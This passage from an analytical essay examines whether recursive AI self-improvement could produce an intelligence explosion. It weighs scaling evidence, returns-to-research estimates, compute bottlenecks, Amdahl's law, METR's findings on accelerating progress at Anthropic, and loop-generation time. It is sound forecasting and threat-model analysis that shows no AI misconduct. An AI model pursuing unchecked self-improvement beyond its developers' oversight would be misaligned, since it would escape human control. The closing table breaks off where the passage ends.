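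One could instead argue that time is the economically relevant measure, since employers pay for labour by the hour, and that the exponential is therefore real. The essay accepts that the data are consistent with both readings. The straight line shows a steady percentage rise in the length of tasks that models can do on this particular test, but neither it nor Epoch AI's straight line can show whether intelligence is rising exponentially.

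### What stays the same on every scale

Whether growth is super-exponential also depends on the scale. Suppose A is one measure of capability and B = log A is another. If A grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth is super-exponential. Ord works out that continuing this pattern gives A = e^(0.05t²), with t in months. But B is then 0.05t², which is quadratic, so its percentage growth rate falls over time.

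But neither measure becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord's main result about scales is that switching between "similar" measures can't create or remove a singularity. He calls two measures similar if each grows without bound whenever the other does. A quantity is similar to both its logarithm and its square.

The reason is clearest from the blow-up condition, which adds up the time needed for each small gain. Let B be any smoothly rising function h(A). If dA/dt = f(A), then B rises at the rate g(B) = h′(A)f(A). A small gain dB equals h′(A)dA, so

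dB/g(B) = dA/f(A)

Both sides equal the same short interval of time. Relabelling the levels of capability can't change how long the system takes to climb from one to the next. If A and B grow without bound together, the total time is either finite for both or infinite for both.

The feedback exponent p is less stable. If dA/dt = kA^p and someone measures A² instead, the exponent becomes 1 + (p − 1)/2. An exponent of 1.2 becomes 1.1, and 0.8 becomes 0.9, so it stays on the same side of 1. Taking a logarithm can move it across 1. In the quadratic example, B has an exponent of ½, which the usual test would classify as slower than exponential growth, even though A grows super-exponentially. So an estimate of p from Elo points or index points can't be compared with one from odds or computing efficiency, although each can still help to test for a singularity.

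Ord's exception concerns scales that aren't similar. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose a system completes 90% of its tasks correctly and improves by one percentage point a month. It fails once in ten tasks at the start, once in 20 after five months and once in 100 after nine. After ten months, its success rate reaches 100% and its mean time between failures becomes infinite. The odds and the chance of winning in the chess table are related in the same way.

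Ord compares an infinite time horizon on METR's measure to a coordinate singularity, an infinity that arises only from the choice of measurements. The original equations for a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removes it. He warns that METR's time horizon is somewhat like the mean time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could do the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability at any length. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing.

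### The missing measurement

To use Ord's result, we need to know f(A), the speed at which capability rises at each level of capability. The result doesn't determine how much an extra point of capability speeds up research, which is where the three feedback rules for a system on a logarithmic curve differ.

Changing the units of the capability score can't show whether the logarithm belongs to the system or to the scale, because the units cancel out. Halving the size of a point doubles the number of points gained from each doubling of resources, but it also halves the effect of each point on research. This leaves a relation between resources and the speed of research that doesn't involve the capability score.

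To find out which feedback rule applies, researchers would have to compare how quickly similar projects advance when they use AI systems with different scores. Epoch AI's benchmarks and METR's tasks don't provide that comparison because they measure success on fixed problems.

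## How steep the measured returns are

Whether a system on a logarithmic curve accelerates depends on how much a gain in efficiency speeds up the research behind the next gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, split that relation into three numbers that researchers can estimate separately. Progress keeps accelerating by itself when

a × b × r > 1

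Here a is the number of points of capability gained each time efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), b is the proportional increase in research effort that one more point brings, and r is the returns ratio. The multiplying rule for closing the loop used the same a and b, and made growth singular when ab was above 1. That rule amounted to assuming r = 1. The size of a point still cancels out in ab.

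Cunningham and colleagues call the result "self-sustaining acceleration". They mean super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with efficiency even if human labour and computing power stay fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for singular growth. Their rough estimate puts the loop below the threshold at present, but not far below. The evidence for the three numbers varies widely in quality.

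### Computing power and capability

The best evidence concerns a, and it began with scaling laws. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that each tenfold increase in computing cut a language model's loss by about 11%. This is the shallow power law that Altman's logarithm approximates. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) related loss to model size and the amount of training data. Its formula includes a constant term, so loss approaches a floor as both increase.

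Cunningham and colleagues still treat the 2022 formula as the basic model of pretraining. But companies have published little about how results scale in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. Loss is also a poor guide to how useful a system is for research.

More recent work therefore relates training compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a slope of about 6.5 points for each e-fold increase in compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling and 15 per tenfold increase. Capability on this scale stays close to a logarithmic curve over many orders of magnitude of compute, which suggests that *a* has been roughly constant.

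Using the same slope for better algorithms also assumes that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling computing power does. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that this doesn't hold exactly, since algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. Data on how much computing power went into individual models have also been scarce since 2024.

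### Research effort and progress in chips

The standard evidence on returns to research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers working on it. To count effective researchers, they divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers.

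For chips, they found the eighteenfold fall in productivity between 1971 and 2014 that Thorstad cites. Research effort doubled about 4.2 times over that period, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, or about once every two years. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5.

Chip design is one of the best-known examples of ideas getting harder to find, yet its r is 5, far above 1. That doesn't mean chip design was on the verge of explosive progress, because better chips did not produce more researchers. In this estimate, everything that better factories and design computers contributed is also credited to researchers.

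### Research effort and progress in AI software

The same method works for AI software. If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady percentage rates for long enough, then

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

with both rates measured in logarithms, or equivalently in doublings per year.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects estimates of this fraction's numerator. Most come from comparing how much computation different generations of systems needed to reach the same performance.

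| Field | What became more efficient | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2017 | Running a system | 15 months |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Training | 16 months |
| Language translation | Training | 4 to 6 months |
| Go | Training | 4 months |
| Dota, a video game | Training | 25 days |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | Training | 8 months |
| Language models, from late 2021 | Cost of running a model | 3.6 months |

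The figures for translation and games cover short periods and rest on rougher analysis, and Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models. They think eight months is too slow because it omits gains made after pretraining. They think the fall in running costs is too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settle on about six months for both training and running, compare this with the growth in the number of researchers, and conclude that r is probably above 1.

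A six-month doubling time means that efficiency quadruples each year. Epoch AI estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Together, these figures give an r between about 1.3 and 2. But the eight-month estimate for language models has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which gives an r anywhere from 0.5 to 2.4 with the same staff growth. r would be higher if it included improvements that let systems do new things, which Eth and Davidson think may matter more than efficiency, but no one can count these.

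Cunningham and colleagues also cite Eth and Davidson, and *Estimating Idea Production* by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), for the more pessimistic-sounding finding that software progress has not been self-sustaining without some further feedback loop. The finding concerns only β, so it is compatible with an r above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r = 1, based on efficiency and research effort both tripling each year. Their measure of research effort includes staff and the computing power that companies use for experiments and for running AI systems as research assistants, with each input weighted by its share of spending. If efficiency tripled while staff only doubled, counting staff alone would give an r of 1.6. But if the stock of research chips more than tripled in the same year, including computing power would give a much lower r.

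Nobody outside the companies knows these spending shares. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to the newest input, internal coding assistance, had grown a hundredfold in six months. If such use made up even 5% of research spending, that growth would raise total research input enough to reduce r from 1 to about 0.7. But the formula would then understate r, because it assumes steady growth, and most of the progress from a sudden jump in effort comes later. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing an estimate of efficiency growth from 2024 with input growth from about the same time, so their r describes a period before coding agents did much of the work.

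### The disputed rate of algorithmic progress

The numerator is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues find 1.5-fold progress in pretraining for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates threefold progress in pretraining. For the whole process of building a model, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold progress, and *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (Ho, 2026) estimates tenfold.

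The table puts each rate into the formula for r, with research effort tripling every year. The last column multiplies r by a and b, using the 6.5 points above and the generous value of b that Cunningham and colleagues derive from a survey of Anthropic's engineers.

| Estimate | Yearly growth in efficiency | Returns ratio (r) | a × b × r (threshold: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 |
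| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1 | 0.56 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| Ho | 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.18 |

With the tenfold estimate, the loop would already be self-sustaining. That result also depends on a survey answer that is almost certainly too high, so it isn't a reason to think the threshold has passed. But the conclusion that the loop falls short depends on which published rate one uses, and the several available rates cover different parts of the process.

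Researchers disagree so much partly because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. They calculate how much capability should have risen from extra computing power alone and attribute the rest to better algorithms, much as economists calculate productivity growth. If the two interact, this division has no single right answer. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which

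capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A is below T, better algorithms raise capability. Once A reaches T, further improvements do nothing until someone builds a larger computer. An analyst who watched both grow together would record steady algorithmic progress and might wrongly expect it to continue on fixed hardware.

They reply that companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger computers. With a fixed stock of chips, the companies would have looked for methods that work well in small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The historical r may therefore be too high or too low for a software-only explosion, and we couldn't tell which from more precise data on past growth.

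In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Garicano and Imas estimate another economic model of AI research. They find that progress has accelerated but that each unit has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. The finding is plausible, but the history of chips shows why it is weak evidence on its own.

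Others argue that growth can be explosive even if the software loop alone doesn't reach the threshold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback loops between research fields and a loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth is explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors together produce a singularity within six years.

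In the version of this result that Cunningham and colleagues derive, the strengths of the separate loops add up. If the software loop had a strength of 0.56, the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.44 to reach 1. But they would take longer to act, because AI has to earn money before anyone can spend that money on chips. The six years also start at full automation of software research, not today.

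### How much a better model speeds up research

Cunningham and colleagues find b the hardest number to measure and have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With r = 1 and a = 6.5, one more index point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

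Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and to meet the threshold at r = 1, those points have to double research effort. The model from Jones's equation assumed that they would, but here the effect has to be measured. In a company where people, experiments and AI systems all contribute, a better model may increase total research effort by much less.

To compare the threshold with experience, they use the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. For the end, they use the fourfold productivity gain that surveyed staff reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The next table repeats the calculation for the lower gains in METR's survey of technical workers, assuming that those gains also came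 over 16 points.

| Source of the figure | Gain over 16 points | Gain per point | a × b × r, with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, low end | 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 |
| METR's survey, high end | 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 |
| Anthropic's survey | 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 |
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | about 12-fold | about 15% | 1 |

All the survey figures are self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and add that a gain on human tasks overstates the overall gain in research, because labour is only one input. Both errors make the loop look stronger than it is. But an average over 16 points can hide a steep rise at the end. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so b is probably increasing.

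They also suggest estimating b from the trade-off between a better model and more copies of an existing one. On this approach, b equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems, multiplied by an exponent that they put between 0.15 and 0.3. With an exponent of 0.3, b would reach the threshold if companies spent about half of their research budgets on running AI, but with an exponent of 0.15, it would fall slightly short even if they spent everything on it. The exponent comes from work done in 2023 and combines studies of different tasks, so it may badly understate what current agents can do. Still, the formula gives a reason to expect b to rise as companies move spending from people to AI.

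In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on the pace of algorithmic progress, and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### What the companies report about themselves

AI companies have released many figures on their use of AI in research, but most measure activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also reports a test comparing Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, in which Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

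A chart of OpenAI's data, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $600 by late August. The researchers presumably find AI useful, but spending is in the denominator of r, so higher spending is evidence of worse returns unless progress rises proportionally.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. The company reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. But according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had said in its August risk report that its models had not reached the point of compressing two years of progress into one. The two statements can both be true, because a task may not go much faster when Claude leads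 it under supervision, and handing over a task that people already did quickly saves little time.

The futurist Ramez Naam gives the most detailed sceptical reading of these figures in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay from the same month. He argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, close to the result from the low end of METR's survey. Cunningham and colleagues reach 0.56 only by accepting a figure they think is too high, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

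His main evidence is OpenAI's record of how often its models completed real research tasks without help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and on 80% of tasks that would take roughly 15 minutes. July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. Extrapolating from the Epoch Capabilities Index, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed 80% of the time on METR's coding tasks of about four hours, which are 16 times longer. He adds that Anthropic's index shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none of them autonomously.

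Naam grants that METR's tasks differ from OpenAI's, so the factor of 16 shouldn't be taken literally. But he is surely right that benchmark scores overstate how much research AI can do alone, and the flat results from January to July count against the view that the loop was strengthening fast at OpenAI. They are weaker evidence about b, because an assistant that needs correction every 15 minutes can still make a researcher much faster, and research would then speed up even if autonomy didn't grow.

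### When agents run out of easy improvements

Experiments on AI agents address the returns more directly than surveys do. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, according to The Decoder. METR estimated the work this took in two ways, by interviewing two of the most active contributors and by having an AI model assess the effort behind each improvement. Both gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers the figure very uncertain.

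Six AI models then tried to improve on the record of March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some optimisations cheaply, but their returns fell much faster than those of human labour and roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks all the apples it can reach and leaves the rest on the tree, after which spending more on the same robot achieves very little.

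These results show steep diminishing returns for a fixed model on one heavily optimised problem. They are poor evidence about what happens when the model itself improves, because a better model can find improvements that the old one couldn't. For the loop to sustain itself, each new model would have to make enough further improvements possible to produce the next one. Testing several generations of models on the same problem, each with a large enough budget to continue until it stops finding improvements, would get closer to measuring that.

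In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam makes a similar argument about running many agents at once. In the experiments he collects, more agents solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. If research depends on a few hard problems, an efficiency gain that only allows more copies to run will add less research effort than the simple model assumes. He concedes that there are fewer experiments than he would like and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result.

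### The doubling of pace at Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from inside one company. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had managed between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The central measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 it had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

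These findings supersede the claim that progress shows no sign of speeding up, at least for Anthropic. People disagreed partly because they were looking at different models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's estimate rose from at least 1.5 in one system card to about 1.7 in another, and that adding unreleased models raised it to 1.9. The public models alone were still consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate.

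METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace without it would be about 1.2, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.6. Staff using the best internal model thought they were 12 times as productive, but METR treated those informal polls as very weak evidence. The gap between 12 and 1.6 suggests that little of a reported gain in personal productivity carries over to the company's rate of progress.

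The same polls do provide weak evidence that b is rising, since staff had reported about half as large a gain a few months earlier with Mythos 5. At r = 1, a doubling of research effort passes the threshold if it comes from a gain of less than 4.5 index points. Establishing that this has happened would take a much better measure than a Slack poll.

Because the index is logarithmic in effective compute, a doubling of its slope implies that the yearly growth factor of effective compute has much more than doubled. Suppose that training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, which are typical industry estimates. If compute kept growing at the same rate, efficiency would now have to be rising about thirtyfold a year, which seems hard to believe. One explanation is that the index overstates the improvement, as METR suspects it might, because it covers tasks whose results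 are easy to check. METR also raises the possibility that growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

Outsiders can do little to check the analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying that it could help other developers go faster. *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind criticised the lack of rigour and argued that spending on computing had grown even faster than capability. METR's statement about training compute only partly answers them, because the extra spending could have gone to experiments or to running AI assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up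 research. He promised an analysis from the company.

Even if the figure of 1.9 is exactly right, it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, since a company might double its pace once by adopting a useful tool and then continue at the new speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes whether the loop sustains itself with a reproduction number, like an epidemic's, that compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of progress. Progress can be rapid while this number is below 1, and it may not visibly accelerate until after the number has passed 1.

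### Why a local estimate can't settle the question

A more accurate estimate of a × b × r would still describe only the stretch of progress over which it was measured. Cunningham and colleagues show how a loop could pass the threshold and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose that training has two parts that cost the same, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that part ten times more efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, a gain of about 1.8 times. Making it a hundred times more efficient brings the gain to just under 2 times, and no further improvement to that part could take it past 2. Measurements taken early in a growth spurt might put the loop well above the threshold.

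An estimate below the threshold is equally limited, because b may rise with each generation of models. If it does, a loop with a strength of 0.5 today could reach 1 in a few years, and an average over the past would be slow to show it. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

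Ord's warning in his Forethought paper therefore applies in both directions. Without strong assumptions about the returns at higher levels of capability, a local measurement can neither confirm singular growth nor rule it out. He adds that measurements of capability are too rough to decide the question near the threshold. The estimated strength of the loop ranges from 0.21 to 1.18 depending only on which published rate of algorithmic progress is used. Ord suggests also tracking how the exponent changes over time, and how quickly and how far companies can shorten the generation time.

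## Inputs that better AI does not multiply

The strength of the loop also depends on what grows alongside AI labour. Suppose the pace of research equals the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Quadrupling labour with a fixed number of chips only doubles the pace. If the chips quadruple too, so does the pace, because the diminishing returns came from not adding chips. Better AI multiplies research labour almost by definition, but it doesn't automatically multiply chips, completed experiments or calendar time.

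### Amdahl's law

rwallace used Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to explain why the curve of capability survives so many breakthroughs. If AI makes most of a job k times faster but leaves a share s of the original working time untouched, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If AI can't speed up 10% of the work, making the other 90% ten times faster makes the whole job 5.3 times faster, and making it a hundred times faster raises that to 9.2 times. The overall speed-up can never exceed ten times, however good the AI becomes. rwallace gave the example of a new algorithm for a task that makes up 5% of a larger problem. Even an infinite speed-up of that task improves the whole by only about 5%.

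His critics accepted the arithmetic but doubted that the slow step would stay slow. Once machines take over the human thinking, saturn argued, nothing guarantees that another bottleneck will appear where it would have the same effect. In reply, rwallace gave the example of self-replicating factories, which people once imagined as a single invention that would end the need for human labour in manufacturing. In practice, he said, automation has increased gradually, and automating the last fraction of the work is too far off to matter for today's plans.

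But a gradual decline in the human share wouldn't have a gradual effect. Cutting the untouched share from 50% to 40% raises Amdahl's limit from 2 to 2.5, while cutting it from 2% to 1% raises the limit from 50 to 100. Tadepalli derives a more general formula for the most that research can achieve with unlimited AI labour, as a multiple of what the human researchers would achieve alone:

limit = 1 / h^(1/(1−σ))

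Here h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1 in his model. If σ is 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's 1/h, and if σ is 0.5, the limit is 1/h². Either way, the limit disappears as h approaches zero, so saturn's reply works for human labour, but it doesn't cover the other inputs research needs.

### Computing power for experiments

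Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could limit the loop: human labour, data, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. They cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has consisted of getting more out of the same data, which would make a data shortage less of a threat. Much of the debate concerns computing power for experiments. An AI researcher still has to train models to test a promising idea, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

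How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. With an elasticity of 2, a company minimizing its costs will raise its ratio of computing power to researchers by 2%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it will raise the ratio by only 0.5%, because chips are then a poor replacement for people.

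Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what follows if AI can do everything a human researcher does and the stock of chips stays fixed. In terms of the returns ratio r, their conditions are:

| Elasticity | Effect of adding labour on fixed chips | Condition for singular growth |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (substitutes) | Research effort eventually rises in step with labour | r is above 1 |
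| Exactly 1 | Research effort keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage than labour | r times labour's share of research spending is above 1 |
| Below 1 (complements) | Research effort approaches a ceiling | Percentage improvements get easier to find as technology advances |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion too.

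In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson explores how low the ceiling might be. The next table applies his formula, which gives labour and computing power equal weight. All figures are multiples of today's pace of software progress, with chips held fixed.

| Elasticity | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Highest possible pace |
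|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make software progress only about six times faster. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply maximum speed-ups of between 2 and about 100 times.

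### What the estimates for AI companies show

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared each company's mix of staff and computing power with the prices of both. When they treated raw computing power as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the largest training runs, it was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

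The results conflict because they use different prices for the second input. Computing power got much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted towards it so strongly that labour's share of the spending fell, as one would expect if the two were substitutes. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to these experiments, as one would expect if labour couldn't replace them.

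Both versions have a serious problem. If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The version with experiments depends on a figure that Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The two estimates range from near-perfect complements to strong substitutes, which covers almost every position in the debate.

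Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and labour for the other third. If only labour grows, every estimate of r therefore falls to a third of its value. An r of 1.5 becomes 0.5, and only an r above 3 would be enough for singular growth. All their own estimates fall below that threshold. They use an elasticity of 1 as a baseline and don't claim to know that it is the true value.

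They would prefer experiments to more statistics of this kind. Their proposals include giving researchers computing budgets of randomly chosen sizes to see how much each group discovers, and testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. The second test needs enough chips for a frontier training run, so few organisations could carry it out. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still cited these two 2025 works on the experimental bottleneck, and still said it "could be" a problem if the two inputs are strong complements.

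### The reply that experiments get cheaper

Eth and Davidson had already named computing power for experiments as a major obstacle to an explosion driven by software alone. They answer that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so AI does multiply this input.

A sceptic can respond that only near-frontier experiments count. More efficient algorithms make experiments and the largest training run more powerful in the same proportion, so they don't increase the number of experiments that can be run near that size. Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were a real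 bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

That argument works well against an elasticity near zero, because no number of new researchers could then have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker against an elasticity of 0.7 or 0.8, since research staff multiplied over the same decade and may have made up for the loss. It also seems to conflict with Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a constant number of experiments, though they counted them per company and Davidson counted worldwide.

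Davidson has a stronger objection to borrowing numbers from manufacturing. Manufacturing studies typically cover situations where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, and their median answer was six times. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments or stop bad ones early, which has no equivalent in a factory. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that researchers could turn to approaches that rely less on computing power, or to algorithmic progress that needs no experiments.

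Some of his case rests on intuition. After discussing with AI researchers what unlimited labour could do, he finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. But how much unlimited labour could do is close to the question in dispute, and he grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. His best guess is that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

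Progress can stay fast for some time even if the pace of research has a ceiling. Suppose the pace jumps to 32 times its present level and stays there, while ideas keep getting harder to find. With β at 0.4, efficiency rises about 5,800-fold before its percentage growth rate falls back to where it started. If efficiency was tripling every year before the jump, this takes about 2.2 years, compared with almost eight at the old rate. With β at 0.8, efficiency rises only 76-fold, in about 13 months. Neither case produces a singularity, and growth is not super-exponential in either case after the initial jump.

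### Friction between agents

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will become central to building AI. But he expects loss and repetition to grow with the number of agents and the amount of computing power, making additional AI labour less valuable. He thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

His example is a researcher who directs AI agents. Going from none to three or four helps a lot. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but very few could think of useful tasks for 300 or 400 every day. He thinks AI managers will soon run into the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. The final bottleneck is then the intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed to run experiments.

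Lambert also thinks the research that agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on one test, but the best researchers balance many goals at once. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the training that follows pretraining, lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He also doubts that companies will let AI systems control billions of dollars' worth of chips without people deciding how to allocate them.

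A reader of Interconnects asked whether this friction is fixed or just today's bottleneck, much the same question saturn put to rwallace. The answer probably depends on the friction. A person's inability to manage 400 agents stops mattering if an AI system can manage them. The sameness of the agents could last longer, and this friction has some support from the experiments Naam collected, in which extra agents helped less and less on hard problems. Lambert offers experience and examples but no measurements. He also forecasts a straight line without specifying the scale, and a straight line on a logarithmic index means exponential growth in effective compute.

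Jones's equation accounts for duplicated work through λ, but it puts no upper limit on the gains from adding researchers. Ho and Whitfill point out that, taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress almost immediately. They argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford couldn't do this in five minutes, because experiments take time to finish and some discoveries have to come before others.

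### The time one turn takes

Ord's Forethought paper examines this limit separately. The equation dA/dt = kA^p models improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, improvement comes in steps, as a company trains a model, puts it to work and uses the results to build another. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether singular growth, which reaches infinity in finite time, is possible.

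If every turn takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many turns can happen before a given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains. If turns shorten fast enough, infinitely many fit into a finite period, and modest gains are enough to make capability grow without limit within that period. The table compares two loops that start at a capability of 1. In the first, every turn takes a year and adds the square of the current level, a rule that would make capability infinite in finite time if it worked continuously. In the second, each turn adds only 1, but turns take 1 year, ½ a year, ¼ of a year and so on.

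| Turns completed | Fixed turns: years elapsed | Fixed turns: capability | Halving turns: years elapsed | Halving turns: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
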